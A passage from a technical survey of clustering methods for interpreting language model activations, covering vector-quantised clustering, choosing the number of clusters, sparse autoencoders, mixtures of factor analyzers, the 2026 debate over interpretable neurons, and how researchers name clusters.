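where h is the activation, ĥ the decoder's reconstruction, z the encoder's output and e the nearest codebook entry. The first term measures how much information the entry has lost, and the second keeps the encoder's outputs close to the codebook.

Vector Quantized Latent Concepts (VQLC), the method of Yu and colleagues, uses a codebook of 400 entries and sets β to 0.25. Its encoder and decoder each consist of a linear map plus a small nonlinear correction. The starting entries are encoder outputs, each chosen to be as far as possible from those already chosen. During training, each entry moves towards a running average of the encoder outputs nearest to it. This is the averaging step of k-means, spread over many small batches. If an entry is not the nearest to any encoder output for 100 training steps, the program can move it to an activation that the codebook fits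 badly. After training, a final pass assigns every token to an entry and averages the encoder outputs in each group.

Like k-means, this method produces a list of averages and assigns each token to a cluster. The clusters are compact in the encoder's space but can have other shapes in the original space, because the encoder may stretch some directions and shrink others. Running time grows with the number of tokens, but memory use hardly grows because the program processes one batch at a time.

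Garg and colleagues use a codebook to predict a later layer from an earlier one. They initialize it with k-means centroids and, during training, choose at random among the five nearest entries, favouring the closer ones. This keeps more of the codebook in use. Their decoder also receives the encoder's outputs directly, so accurate predictions don't show that the codebook entries alone contain the necessary information.

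### How VQLC compares with the alternatives

Yu and colleagues compared VQLC with k-means and with the hierarchical method from *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024). They tested four language models on three classification tasks: film reviews, toxic comments and news topics. They trained BERT and RoBERTa further on each task, but only prompted the text generators Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-3B. They measured how time and memory use changed with the number of tokens only for Qwen on film reviews.

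| Method | Time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| VQLC | 1 minute at 10,000 tokens, 9 minutes at 500,000 | 1.9 GB at 10,000 tokens, 2.5 GB at 500,000 |
| k-means | 1 minute at 10,000 tokens, 7 minutes at 500,000 | 1.8 GB at 10,000 tokens, 17.5 GB at 500,000 |
| Hierarchical | 3.5 hours at 100,000 tokens | 229 GB at 200,000 tokens, failed beyond that |

Hierarchical clustering is clearly a poor choice at this scale. The batch-processing method's memory advantage over k-means comes from the batching, which some versions of k-means also use. Those versions would avoid most of the growth in memory. k-means was also slightly faster.

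Yu and colleagues tested whether the clusters mattered to the models' predictions by removing the part of each prediction's activation that points along its cluster's average, then measuring how much the model's confidence changed. VQLC's clusters produced the largest change in 6 of the 9 settings with RoBERTa, Llama and Qwen, and in 7 of 12 when BERT is included. Its clearest lead was on toxic comments with Llama, where confidence changed by 0.123, compared with 0.080 for hierarchical clustering and 0.050 for k-means. Many of the other margins are tiny. On toxic comments with Qwen, the change was 0.168 for VQLC and 0.167 for hierarchical clustering, but VQLC's own results varied by 0.016 between runs.

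The starting point could matter more than the choice of algorithm. On news data with Qwen, the three methods scored between 0.195 and 0.203. When VQLC started from a random codebook instead, its score rose from 0.195 to 0.226.

Three language models (Claude Haiku, Gemini Flash and DeepSeek) also ranked the methods' explanations for 50 inputs in each setting. VQLC had the best average rank in 8 of the 12 settings, hierarchical clustering in 3 and k-means in 1. For Llama, the rankings did not match the removal test. VQLC caused the largest change in confidence on all three tasks but did not rank first on any of them. On news, the judges strongly preferred k-means, whose clusters had the least effect on Llama's confidence, although the judges agreed with one another less in this setting than in any other. The judges received the text, the model's prediction and a sample of each cluster's contents,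 so their rankings can show which cluster sounded like a good reason for the prediction, but not whether the model had used it.

Finally, Yu and colleagues compared VQLC with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). To make the two comparable, they assigned each token to its most active SAE feature and averaged the tokens in each group. On a newer Qwen model, removing the VQLC average changed confidence more than removing the SAE average on all three tasks. On film reviews, the change was 0.296 for VQLC and 0.058 for the SAE. But assigning tokens this way turns the SAE into a clustering method and discards every feature except each token's strongest.

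They also switched SAE features off directly, and the results were closer. On toxic comments with Qwen, switching off the five most active features changed confidence by 0.327, compared with 0.304 for VQLC. On news with a Gemma model, switching off a single feature changed it by 0.197, compared with 0.180 for VQLC. VQLC had the larger effect in the other four settings. Even these numbers are hard to compare, because a cluster's average includes everything its members share, so removing it may be a much larger change than switching off one feature. The tests support VQLC as a method that takes little compute to find clusters that matter to the output, but they don't show that clusters describe activations better than features do.

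### Measures for choosing K

The SSE alone is not enough to choose K, because it keeps falling as K grows and reaches zero when every activation has its own cluster. The table shows the lowest possible SSE for the six points, along with two scores designed to correct for this.

| K | SSE | Average silhouette | Variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 202.67 | – | – |
| 2 | 10.67 | 0.80 | 72 |
| 3 | 7.33 | 0.45 | 40 |
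| 4 | 4.00 | 0.10 | 33 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 0.05 | 25 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | – |

The elbow method plots the SSE against K and picks the point where the curve bends, which here is clearly 2. But the curve bends even when there are no clusters. If points fill a line evenly, cutting it into K equal pieces reduces the SSE to 1/K² of its original value. The resulting curve (1, 0.25, 0.11, 0.06, ...) also seems to have an elbow. Schubert tried seven formulas for locating the elbow on artificial data with 25 clusters and got values of K from 3 to 38.

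The silhouette compares each activation's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the next one:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the activation's average distance to the other members of its cluster, and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. For (0,0) with K = 2, a is 2 and b is 12.3, so s is 0.84. A value near 1 means the activation is well inside its cluster, a value near 0 means it is on a boundary, and a negative value means it is closer to another cluster. An activation alone in its cluster gets 0 by convention. Researchers average s over all activations and pick the K with the highest average.

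The silhouette needs at least two clusters, so it cannot identify data with only one group. It gave 4 clusters on Schubert's evenly spread data and 3 on a single round cloud. On the data with 25 clusters it gave 21, because some touching clusters stayed joined. The full version also takes a lot of computation, since it uses the distances between all pairs of activations.

Schubert prefers other measures, including the variance ratio criterion, which divides the spread between clusters by the spread within them:

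VRC = [(SSE₁ − SSE_K) / (K − 1)] / [SSE_K / (N − K)]

Choosing the number of clusters (K) with the highest score recovered all 25 clusters in the artificial data. On the evenly spread data, however, it gave 9 clusters when K could go up to 10, and 20 when K could go up to 25. A researcher who looks only for the highest score will therefore always find clusters, even if there are none.

K-means needs a separate run for each number of clusters, K, and *DISCERN* (2019) notes that this can become impractical when nobody knows the largest value worth trying. Ward's method needs only one run because it produces a single tree that contains the clusters for every K.

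Dalvi and colleagues tried the elbow and silhouette methods on BERT's activations and found neither reliable. They chose K = 1,000 based on cluster sizes, to avoid having many clusters with more than 1,000 tokens or fewer than five different words. This rule is arbitrary, but it keeps the clusters to a size people can read.

### Choosing K by what the network does

All of these measures concern the geometry of the activations. When the goal is to explain the network, it makes sense to ask how many clusters are needed to predict its output. A researcher can train a surrogate model on the cluster assignments alone and measure how often it agrees with the network. If it agrees on 70% of inputs with 10 clusters, 88% with 50, and 93% with either 100 or 200, then 100 is a reasonable choice because adding more doesn't improve the predictions. The researcher has to measure agreement on new inputs,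 because a surrogate with one cluster per activation would agree with the network on every recorded input without explaining anything.

The best choice depends on which layers are clustered. *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs* classifies photographs of birds using ten clusters per species. Its accuracy on test photographs was 75.2% with clusters from the network's final block, close to the network's own 79.1%, but only 52.8% with clusters that combined the last three blocks. These figures measure agreement with the correct species. Agreement with the network's own output is a better measure, because a surrogate that explains the network should also reproduce its mistakes.

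This way of choosing K can also stop at too small a value, because last-layer clusters may only repeat the network's output. For a classifier with four news topics, four clusters may be enough for the surrogate, but a researcher who wants to know which kinds of sports article the network distinguishes will need more.

### Why there is often no single right K

When K is too small, unrelated activations share a cluster. With K = 1, the centroid of the six points is (4.67,4.67), which is in the empty space between the groups and resembles none of the points. In a language model, the sign is a cluster whose name needs an "or", such as "percentages or football clubs". When K is too large, one group splits into several clusters. With K = 4, (2,0) is in a different cluster from (0,0) and (0,2), although all three belong to the same group. In a language model, several clusters would have the same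 name.

Between these extremes, several numbers of clusters may be equally good. In Schubert's data with 25 clusters, going from 7 to 8 gave the largest improvement because it separated the main groups. Going from 24 to 25 corrected the division of three overlapping clusters in the middle. He considers both 8 and 25 useful for different purposes, and concludes that cluster analysis has no "optimal" solution.

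Activations often have this kind of nested structure. Dalvi and colleagues asked annotators whether clusters next to each other in the tree would still form a meaningful group if merged, and they said yes for 142 of 187. For example, a cluster of American rock bands and a cluster of British rock bands would merge into a cluster of rock bands. A K of 1,000 would be too large for someone interested in rock bands in general, but about right for someone who wants to know whether the model separates them by country.

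Sometimes the choice of K makes little difference. Yu and colleagues tried 200, 400 and 800 codebook entries with RoBERTa on news, and removing a cluster's average changed the model's confidence by 0.720, 0.729 and 0.712, respectively. On this measure, 200 clusters would do as well as 800, with a quarter as many to read. Having fewer clusters matters when people must label them. Dalvi and colleagues had annotators label only 279 of the 1,000 clusters from BERT's last layer because the work was so expensive.

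## When one activation carries several concepts

A sentence can be French, angry and about tax at once. k-means, Ward's method and vector quantisation all put its activation in exactly one cluster. That cluster's label then has to describe either the whole combination or only the property that changes the activation most.

Suppose a layer encodes these three properties along three directions at right angles. French moves the activation by 3, anger by 2 and tax by 1, so the eight possible combinations are the corners of a box. With K = 2, the best clustering separates French from everything else, and the SSE falls from 28 to 10. The clusters don't distinguish anger or tax, although the layer encodes both. Separating by anger as well takes four clusters, and separating by all three properties takes eight.

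Each additional yes-or-no property doubles the number of possible combinations. Twenty independent properties have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, but twenty directions are enough to describe them all. A codebook of 400 entries has room for every combination of eight properties (256) but not of nine (512). A sample of 100,000 activations would contain about one activation for every ten combinations of twenty properties.

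Needing a separate cluster for every combination of properties is the worst case. The properties of real texts are not independent, and most combinations are rare or never occur, so a few hundred clusters may cover the common ones. Sometimes the combination itself matters. If a spam filter blocks messages only when they mention money and contain a link, a cluster of such messages explains the blocking well. But a cluster of angry French tax complaints doesn't show which of the three properties affected the output, and the clustering doesn't link the anger in those complaints to the anger in a cluster of English film reviews.

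### More directions than dimensions

The alternative is to describe an activation as a sum of directions, called features, that each stand for one property. A layer with 4,096 numbers has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model probably distinguishes many more properties than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks get around this limit by letting the directions overlap.

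Two dimensions can hold three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Multiplying the activation by a feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adding the products gives a reading of how active that feature is. If only the first feature is active, the activation is (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting negative readings to zero gives the right answer. If the first two are active together, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the right features appear at half their strength. If all three are active, their directions cancel and every reading is zero.

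Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at a time, which researchers call sparsity. Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025) recount in *SplInterp* that Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in a toy model in 2022, where it arose in response to sparse features. Large layers make superposition easier, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about ±0.016. Each active feature therefore causes little interference, but the interference adds up when many are active.

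Researchers proposed superposition to explain polysemanticity, the observation that single neurons respond to unrelated things. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition is only one explanation for it. For example, two features along (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so two neurons can represent them without superposition, yet both neurons respond to both features. A rotation would give each feature its own neuron.

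### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the features without knowing in advance what they are. It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a code z, a list with one entry per feature, and the decoder turns the code back into an approximation of x:

z = ρ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. The code is usually much longer than the activation, but the function ρ sets most of the code's entries to zero. Options for ρ include ReLU, which zeroes negative entries, JumpReLU, which zeroes entries below a threshold, and TopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the largest entries.

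Training adjusts the weights to minimise

L = Σ_x ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ × (a penalty for active entries)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The penalty, often the sum of the entries' absolute values, favours codes with few active features, and λ sets the balance between the two. TopK needs no penalty because it already limits the number of active entries.

If the encoder and decoder both use the three overlapping features as weights, with ReLU and no biases, the encoder turns the activation (1, 0) into the code (1, 0, 0), and the decoder rebuilds the activation exactly. The activation (0.5, 0.87) gets the code (0.5, 0.5, 0), which identifies the right features, but the decoder returns only half of the activation. Training would adjust the weights to make such errors small on average.

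In an ideal SAE, "French", "angry" and "about tax" each have their own feature, and the feature for anger is active in both complaints and film reviews. Budd and colleagues cite the best-known success, an SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which researchers used to make the model talk about the bridge incessantly. Budd and colleagues also cite a Google DeepMind team that found SAEs did worse than linear probes on a practical task and concluded that SAEs were useful but would not transform the field. Another difficulty is that two SAEs trained from different random starting weights may learn different features.

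### k-means as an SAE with one active feature

Budd and colleagues show that an SAE generalises k-means. K-means is the case where the code has one entry per cluster, the encoder puts a 1 in the entry for the nearest centroid and 0 everywhere else, and each column of the decoder is a centroid. The decoder then outputs the nearest centroid, so the reconstruction error is the squared distance from x to that centroid. Without a penalty, the loss is exactly the SSE. K-means therefore describes each activation with one active feature, which always has size 1.

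An SAE's encoder can even make the same choice of centroid. If row i of the encoder is the centroid c_i, with a bias of −½‖c_i‖², the entry before ρ is

c_i · x − ½‖c_i‖² = ½‖x‖² − ½‖x − c_i‖²

The term ½‖x‖² is the same for every i, so the largest entry belongs to the nearest centroid. With the centroids (0.67, 0.67) and (8.67, 8.67) from the six-point example, the point (2, 0) gets entries of 0.89 and −57.8. Keeping only the largest entry puts the point in the lower cluster, as k-means did.

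An SAE relaxes both restrictions because several features can be active at once and their sizes can vary. With 20 entries, k-means divides the space into 20 regions. A TopK SAE that keeps three of the 20 can divide it into 1,140 regions, one for each choice of three, and a ReLU SAE can divide it into up to 1,048,576.

This flexibility is limited because the SAE must use the same list of directions in every region. Budd and colleagues prove that an autoencoder free to use a different linear map in each region would be more accurate. The best such autoencoder divides the space much as k-means does, then applies PCA inside each region. In their test on 100 points from three clusters in two dimensions, the SAE had a smaller error than k-means but a larger one than k-means with one principal component per cluster.

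With the more accurate method, the same entry of the code can mean different things in different regions of the space. The first entry might separate formal from informal writing in one region and singular from plural nouns in another. The SAE uses the same list of directions throughout the space, so it is more useful to a researcher who wants to find anger wherever it occurs, provided that anger is a single direction everywhere.

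### Regions with directions inside them

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, doubt that one list of directions is enough. Suppose a model arranges the twelve months in a ring. A ring needs at least two dimensions, so no single direction stands for "month", and an SAE may spread the ring over many features without indicating that they belong together. Shafran and colleagues therefore use a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), which keeps the regions of a clustering but adds directions inside each one:

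x = μ_k + W_k z + ε

Here μ_k is the centroid of region k, the columns of W_k are its directions, z is how far x lies along each direction, and ε is noise. In the six-point example, the upper group has centroid (8.67, 8.67). If it has one direction, running from upper left to lower right, the point (10, 8) is approximately the centroid plus (1, −1), with (0.33, 0.33) left over as noise. k-means would describe all three points in the group by the centroid alone.

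Training adjusts the centroids, directions, noise and relative frequencies of the regions to make the recorded activations as probable as possible. The program then assigns each activation to the region most likely to have produced it, taking the region's shape into account. An activation at the edge of a wide region can therefore be assigned to that region even if a narrow region's centroid is closer, whereas k-means always chooses the nearest centroid.

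Rotating the columns of W_k among themselves gives the same distribution, so only the space they span is meaningful. MFA can therefore show that a region varies in ten dimensions, but it can't determine which ten directions to name.

Shafran and colleagues trained 12 MFAs, each on 100 million residual-stream activations from The Pile, a large collection of texts. They took the activations from two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each MFA divided the activation space into about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, with ten directions per region. They ran k-means on a sample of 4 million activations to get the starting centroids.

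Some regions were narrow, such as one for the token "National". Moving an activation to this region's centroid made words like "Museum" and "Championship" more likely, while the region's directions separated sports leagues from political committees. Other regions were broad, such as one for genres of fiction, whose directions separated fantasy from television series and detective stories. Adding regions made more of them narrow in Gemma, but most of Llama's stayed broad even with 32,000 regions. The same algorithm can therefore group activations mainly by word in one model and by topic in another.

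Many concepts also spanned several regions. Happiness and surprise, for example, had their own regions within a larger neighbourhood of emotions. Shafran and colleagues had a language model compare 670 regions with their three nearest neighbours. The model judged that 61% of the regions shared a theme with at least one neighbour, and 20% with all three. Searching nearby centroids may therefore recover a concept that a large K has split up.

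### Comparing regions with SAE features

Shafran and colleagues then broke 50 activations into parts with each method and calculated the share of each activation that people could interpret, weighting every part by its length. For example, if a centroid has length 9, the offset from it has length 3, and only the centroid is interpretable, the share is 0.75. The average share was 0.96 for MFA and 0.29 for published SAEs.

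The two methods were judged very differently, however. An MFA description has only two parts, the centroid and the offset. For the offset, graduate students checked whether an activation's nearest neighbours within the region shared a concept with it that was weak or absent in the farthest points, without having to name any single direction. An SAE description has many parts, and each had to match the text on its own. A language model compared the text with feature descriptions from the website Neuronpedia, which come from automated summaries of the inputs that activate each feature most strongly. A poor summary would therefore count against the SAE even if the feature were coherent. The language model's agreement with human annotators was substantial but far from perfect (a kappa of 0.61, where 1 is complete agreement). The gap from 0.29 to 0.96 is so wide that some of it may remain in a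 fairer comparison, but it doesn't show that MFA is three times as interpretable.

The share also does not account for how much of the activation the description leaves out (the reconstruction error). SAEs had a smaller error than the largest MFA in two of the four layers and a larger one in the other two, although Shafran and colleagues write that SAEs were more accurate throughout. The error of k-means was 1.3 to 1.5 times that of an MFA with the same number of regions, so the directions inside the regions capture something that centroids miss.

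A more demanding test, localisation, checks whether a method can isolate the part of an activation that controls a particular aspect of the output. The researchers swap that part between two inputs and see whether the answer changes as it should. One group of tasks covers the country, continent and language of cities. In another, the method has to isolate the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. The table gives accuracy in per cent. DAS, which learns the relevant directions from labelled examples, is the strongest supervised method.

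| Model and task | PCA | SAE | MFA | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, multiple choice | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
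| Llama, multiple choice | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

MFA beat the SAEs on every task, though plain PCA did better than MFA on multiple choice with Llama. For these tests, Shafran and colleagues used small MFAs, with 25 to 250 regions, instead of the large ones described above. They trained them on the benchmark's own training examples and reported results for the best settings, which probably gave MFA an advantage over general-purpose SAEs.

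With the directions removed and only the centroids kept, the scores in Gemma stayed at 86 on continent, 64 on language and 59 on country, but fell from 80 to 39 on multiple choice. Knowing an activation's region was enough to locate facts about a city. The position of the correct option varied within regions, so a researcher who recorded only cluster labels would have missed it.

Shafran and colleagues also tried a single factor analyzer, which has directions but only one region, and it matched MFA on facts about cities. Either regions or directions alone are enough for those facts, so the results don't show that the facts are stored as regions. On multiple choice, the single factor analyzer reached only about 35% in both models, so that task needs both regions and directions.

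Finally, they tested steering, which means changing activations to make a model write about a chosen concept. They had the models continue the words "I think that" while they moved the activation towards a centroid or added an SAE feature to it. GPT-4o-mini rated the results for fluency and for whether they expressed the concept. The median score for centroids was roughly double that for SAE features on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, except at the earlier of the two layers. Using more regions didn't consistently help. Telling the model which concept to discuss worked better than any of the unsupervised methods, as did ReFT-r1, a supervised method. Steering with centroids is therefore more useful as evidence that they affect what the model writes than as a way to control the output.

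MFA also shares a weakness with k-means. It assigns every activation to a region, even if the activation is unlike anything in the training texts and no region fits. A large reconstruction error can serve as a warning, but the region's name will be misleading.

### The case for single neurons

SAEs and MFA both build new units because researchers had concluded that a network's own neurons were too hard to interpret. In 2026, several groups challenged that conclusion by studying the neurons in a transformer's MLP layers. The network applies a nonlinear function to each of these neurons separately, so rotating their axes would change the result, whereas the choice of axes in the residual stream is arbitrary. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for describing a model's computation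 as SAE features are.

The dispute became much more prominent in October, when Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire published a long essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that he and others had misread the evidence for superposition. The most famous example was a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese news article about the essay, the neuron responds to V shapes, including foxes' faces, flames and the jets from fireboats, while round shapes lower its activation. Older visualisation methods had generated images full of fur and whiskers, partly because the training data contained so many animals.

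Cammarata also retrained the network with modern improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. He had originally found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer, and now counts 99% to 100% as easily interpretable. In another experiment, which 高 describes, he reduced one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network from scratch. Each of the ten neurons covered a broader but coherent category, such as curves at many angles. If networks combine unrelated features when they have too few neurons, each neuron should have responded to a mix of unrelated things. This is good evidence against superposition in that layer, although one layer of an image network may not be representative of language models. 高 also reports that SAE features responded to a range of inputs several times as broad as the original neurons did, whereas separating the concepts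 should have made the range narrower.

Cammarata gives preliminary estimates for the language model Qwen3-32B, treating a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. About 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, the project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. He attributes most remaining cases of apparent polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron acquires related uses during training. For example, one neuron that responded to the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself".

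Whether that counts as one job is debatable. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on how weak an activation is included and on what counts as a single thing. With a flexible enough definition, almost any set of inputs has something in common, a problem that also arises when naming clusters. Gradual growth explains why "iy" and "do it yourself" share a neuron, but someone who knows only that the neuron is active still can't tell which of them the text contains.

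### Clustering what one neuron does

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) reported Goodfire's measurements of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In this kind of model, a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss, which measures its prediction error, by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its rare, extreme activations.

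They then used clustering to count each neuron's roles. They traced the subcircuits each neuron belongs to, meaning the earlier neurons that drive it and the later ones that use its output, and grouped these subcircuits into clusters called modes. Two texts that activate a neuron equally strongly can belong to different modes if the neuron plays a different role in each. Most neurons had either one mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

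Clustering a single neuron's activations is promising because it avoids much of the combinatorial problem. A whole activation may reflect twenty properties at once, so clusters of whole activations have to cover combinations of those properties. A single neuron has only a few roles, and a handful of clusters may be enough to list them. The clusters also depend on how the network produces and uses the activation, rather than on distance alone.

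Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write descriptions of the neurons, then tested the descriptions. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though random text is easier to rule out than text on a related subject. In a harder test, they replaced the neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues still describe some neurons as genuinely polysemantic.

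Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, because the tool is called John the Ripper. They found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

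Clusters have the same ambiguity. A cluster of texts about passwords and Gospels would seem meaningless to someone who read only the texts, but would make sense to someone who also looked at the predicted next word. This is a reason to record what the model does with each member before dismissing a cluster as incoherent.

Shone and Dunlap interpret a neuron's output with the J-lens, a tool for reading concepts from a model's intermediate layers, so their figure depends on the tool's reliability. The J-lens averages measurements over many token positions, some of which are noisy. In October, Anthropic described an improved version that clusters each layer's activations, fits a separate measurement to each cluster, and mostly discards the clusters that give poor results. Even crude clusters can be useful for cleaning data, whether or not anyone can name them.

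In their companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) test whether readable neurons are useful in practice. They report that the neurons they selected were generally better at finding harmful text than keyword or similarity searches, though classifiers trained on labelled examples usually did better still. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

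### Replies to the neuron-based view

In one response on the forum LessWrong, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked which prompts and documents Goodfire's results were based on. The original reason for studying a network's internals was to anticipate its behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so descriptions that work on ordinary text may fail where they matter most. Clusters also need to be tested on the inputs that testingthewaters suggests for these descriptions: gibberish, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself.

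Another reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), questioned how far the sparsity result generalises. It measured how many neurons 23 open models, with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, have to keep for each token if their loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token. The number also rose with size in the Qwen3, OLMo and Granite families.

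inneratom-ai puts the share for Goodfire's own model at about 18% rather than 7.8%, because Tigges and colleagues did not count one expert that processes every token. Ranking all the neurons together instead of layer by layer lowers it to 12%. These figures are consistent with the claim that individual neurons are readable, but they mean that a full account of one prediction could involve hundreds of thousands of neurons, so a coarser summary, such as a cluster, is still useful.

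inneratom-ai also used k-means to check why neurons in mixture-of-experts models look so selective. An expert processes only the tokens that the router sends to it, so its neurons may seem specialised just because those tokens are alike. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with k-means instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent cleanness therefore came from sorting the tokens first. The check did not include Goodfire's model, whose router depends much less on which token it receives. The same caution applies to anyone who clusters activations and then looks for neurons specific to a cluster, because narrowing down the inputs makes many neurons look specialised.

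Older evidence also counts against explaining networks through single neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an early image network, principal components gave more complete and easier-to-understand explanations than neurons did. Cammarata might reply that old architectures were unusually messy, as he found with InceptionV1, so this result may not carry over to newer networks.

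The two sides may also be right about different parts of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. She argues that the residual stream has a much greater need for compression, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If she is right, the findings about neurons offer little help with most of the clusters discussed so far, because researchers usually record the residual stream. They could record MLP neurons instead and describe each cluster by the neurons most active in it. That would make the clusters easier to name, but each token would still activate thousands of neurons and belong to only one cluster.

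## Naming the clusters

A clustering algorithm returns only assignments, such as "activation 81,204 belongs to cluster 212". Someone still has to work out what the members of cluster 212 have in common. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey, defines a "concept" as a description of a learned pattern in terms people can understand. A label can easily be understandable without matching the pattern, and so meet only half of this definition.

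### Reading the members

The simplest way to name a cluster is to read its members, starting with those nearest the centroid. These are the most typical by the algorithm's measure, and what they share is usually easy to see. But they are also more alike than the rest of the cluster, so a careful reader also checks a random sample of members, along with some activations from the neighbouring cluster to see whether the name fits those too. The name "decimals", for example, fits BERT's cluster of percentages but fits the neighbouring cluster of money amounts just as well.

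A cluster's centroid can be a poor guide even to what is typical of the cluster. Dalvi and colleagues assigned new words to the BERT cluster with the nearest centroid, but the assignments were inaccurate. They attribute this to the clusters' irregular shapes. For example, the centroid of a crescent-shaped cluster lies in the hollow, so the members nearest to it all come from the inner edge.

People can also do the grouping themselves. In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues gave five people about 1,500 highlighted regions from photographs of 12 bird species. Each region was responsible for a strong activation in a small network that imitated an image classifier. The participants sorted the regions into groups, named the groups, and left out any regions they could not make sense of. They recognised something in a large fraction of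 the regions and agreed to a significant extent about what it was. The final explanation listed unnamed regions as "other".

### What annotators found in BERT

Dalvi and colleagues carried out the founding study of this kind for language models. Most earlier work had tested whether networks represent categories that linguists already use, such as nouns, and such tests cannot discover new categories. Dalvi and colleagues instead gave three annotators 279 randomly chosen clusters from BERT's last layer.

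The annotators saw each cluster as a word cloud, along with the sentences the words came from. They were asked whether the cluster was meaningful and answered "yes", "no" or "can't judge". If they answered "yes", they chose a label from a list or added a new one to it. The labels run from general to specific, as in "semantic:entertainment:sport:ice_hockey", and a cluster could have several. A final step resolved disagreements.

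The annotators found 243 clusters (87%) meaningful and 36 not. They used 174 different labels, of which 152 concerned meaning, 11 spelling or capitalisation, 10 word class and 1 position in the sentence. Some of this imbalance may arise because annotators were told to look for meaning first and syntax second.

Several clusters did not correspond to any standard linguistic category. For instance, BERT separated land, sea and flying animals. Another cluster contained "Moms", "Granny" and "Aunt" along with "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny". It also included "housekeeping", from a headline about welfare staff that does not indicate anyone's gender. Dalvi and colleagues call the cluster "feminine roles" and treat it as a sign of bias in the training data. But "domestic life" would fit most of these words too, and it suggests a much less worrying explanation. Checking whether the cluster includes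 "butler" or "actress" could test the two names.

### Matching clusters to known labels

Annotation is slow, so researchers also compare clusters automatically with existing categories. A cluster C matches a category H if

|C ∩ H| / |C| ≥ θ

The left side is the share of the cluster's members that belong to the category, and θ is usually 0.9. A cluster of 50 words matches "noun" if 46 of them are nouns (92%), but not if 44 are (88%).

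By this rule, 297 of the 1,000 clusters in BERT's last layer matched a part of speech. Capitalisation accounted for 229 matches, and no other set of categories accounted for more than 96. A cluster can match more than one set. When Dalvi and colleagues merged the parts of speech into nine broad classes, about half of the clusters matched one. They conclude that BERT has learned coarser categories than linguists use. That may be true, but merging categories can never reduce the number of matches, and merging them all into one would make every cluster match.

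Some of the unmatched clusters combined two known categories, such as singular and plural nouns for food and plants. Others had a clear pattern that was not on the list, such as compound words, and some had no pattern anyone could find. Matching therefore greatly underestimates how many clusters people can interpret.

Training a model on a task can make its clusters match human-defined categories much more closely. In *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, 83% to 87% of last-layer clusters matched a part of speech after training on part-of-speech tagging. The exceptions included a mixture of adjectives and proper nouns for countries, such as "Swedish" and "Sweden".

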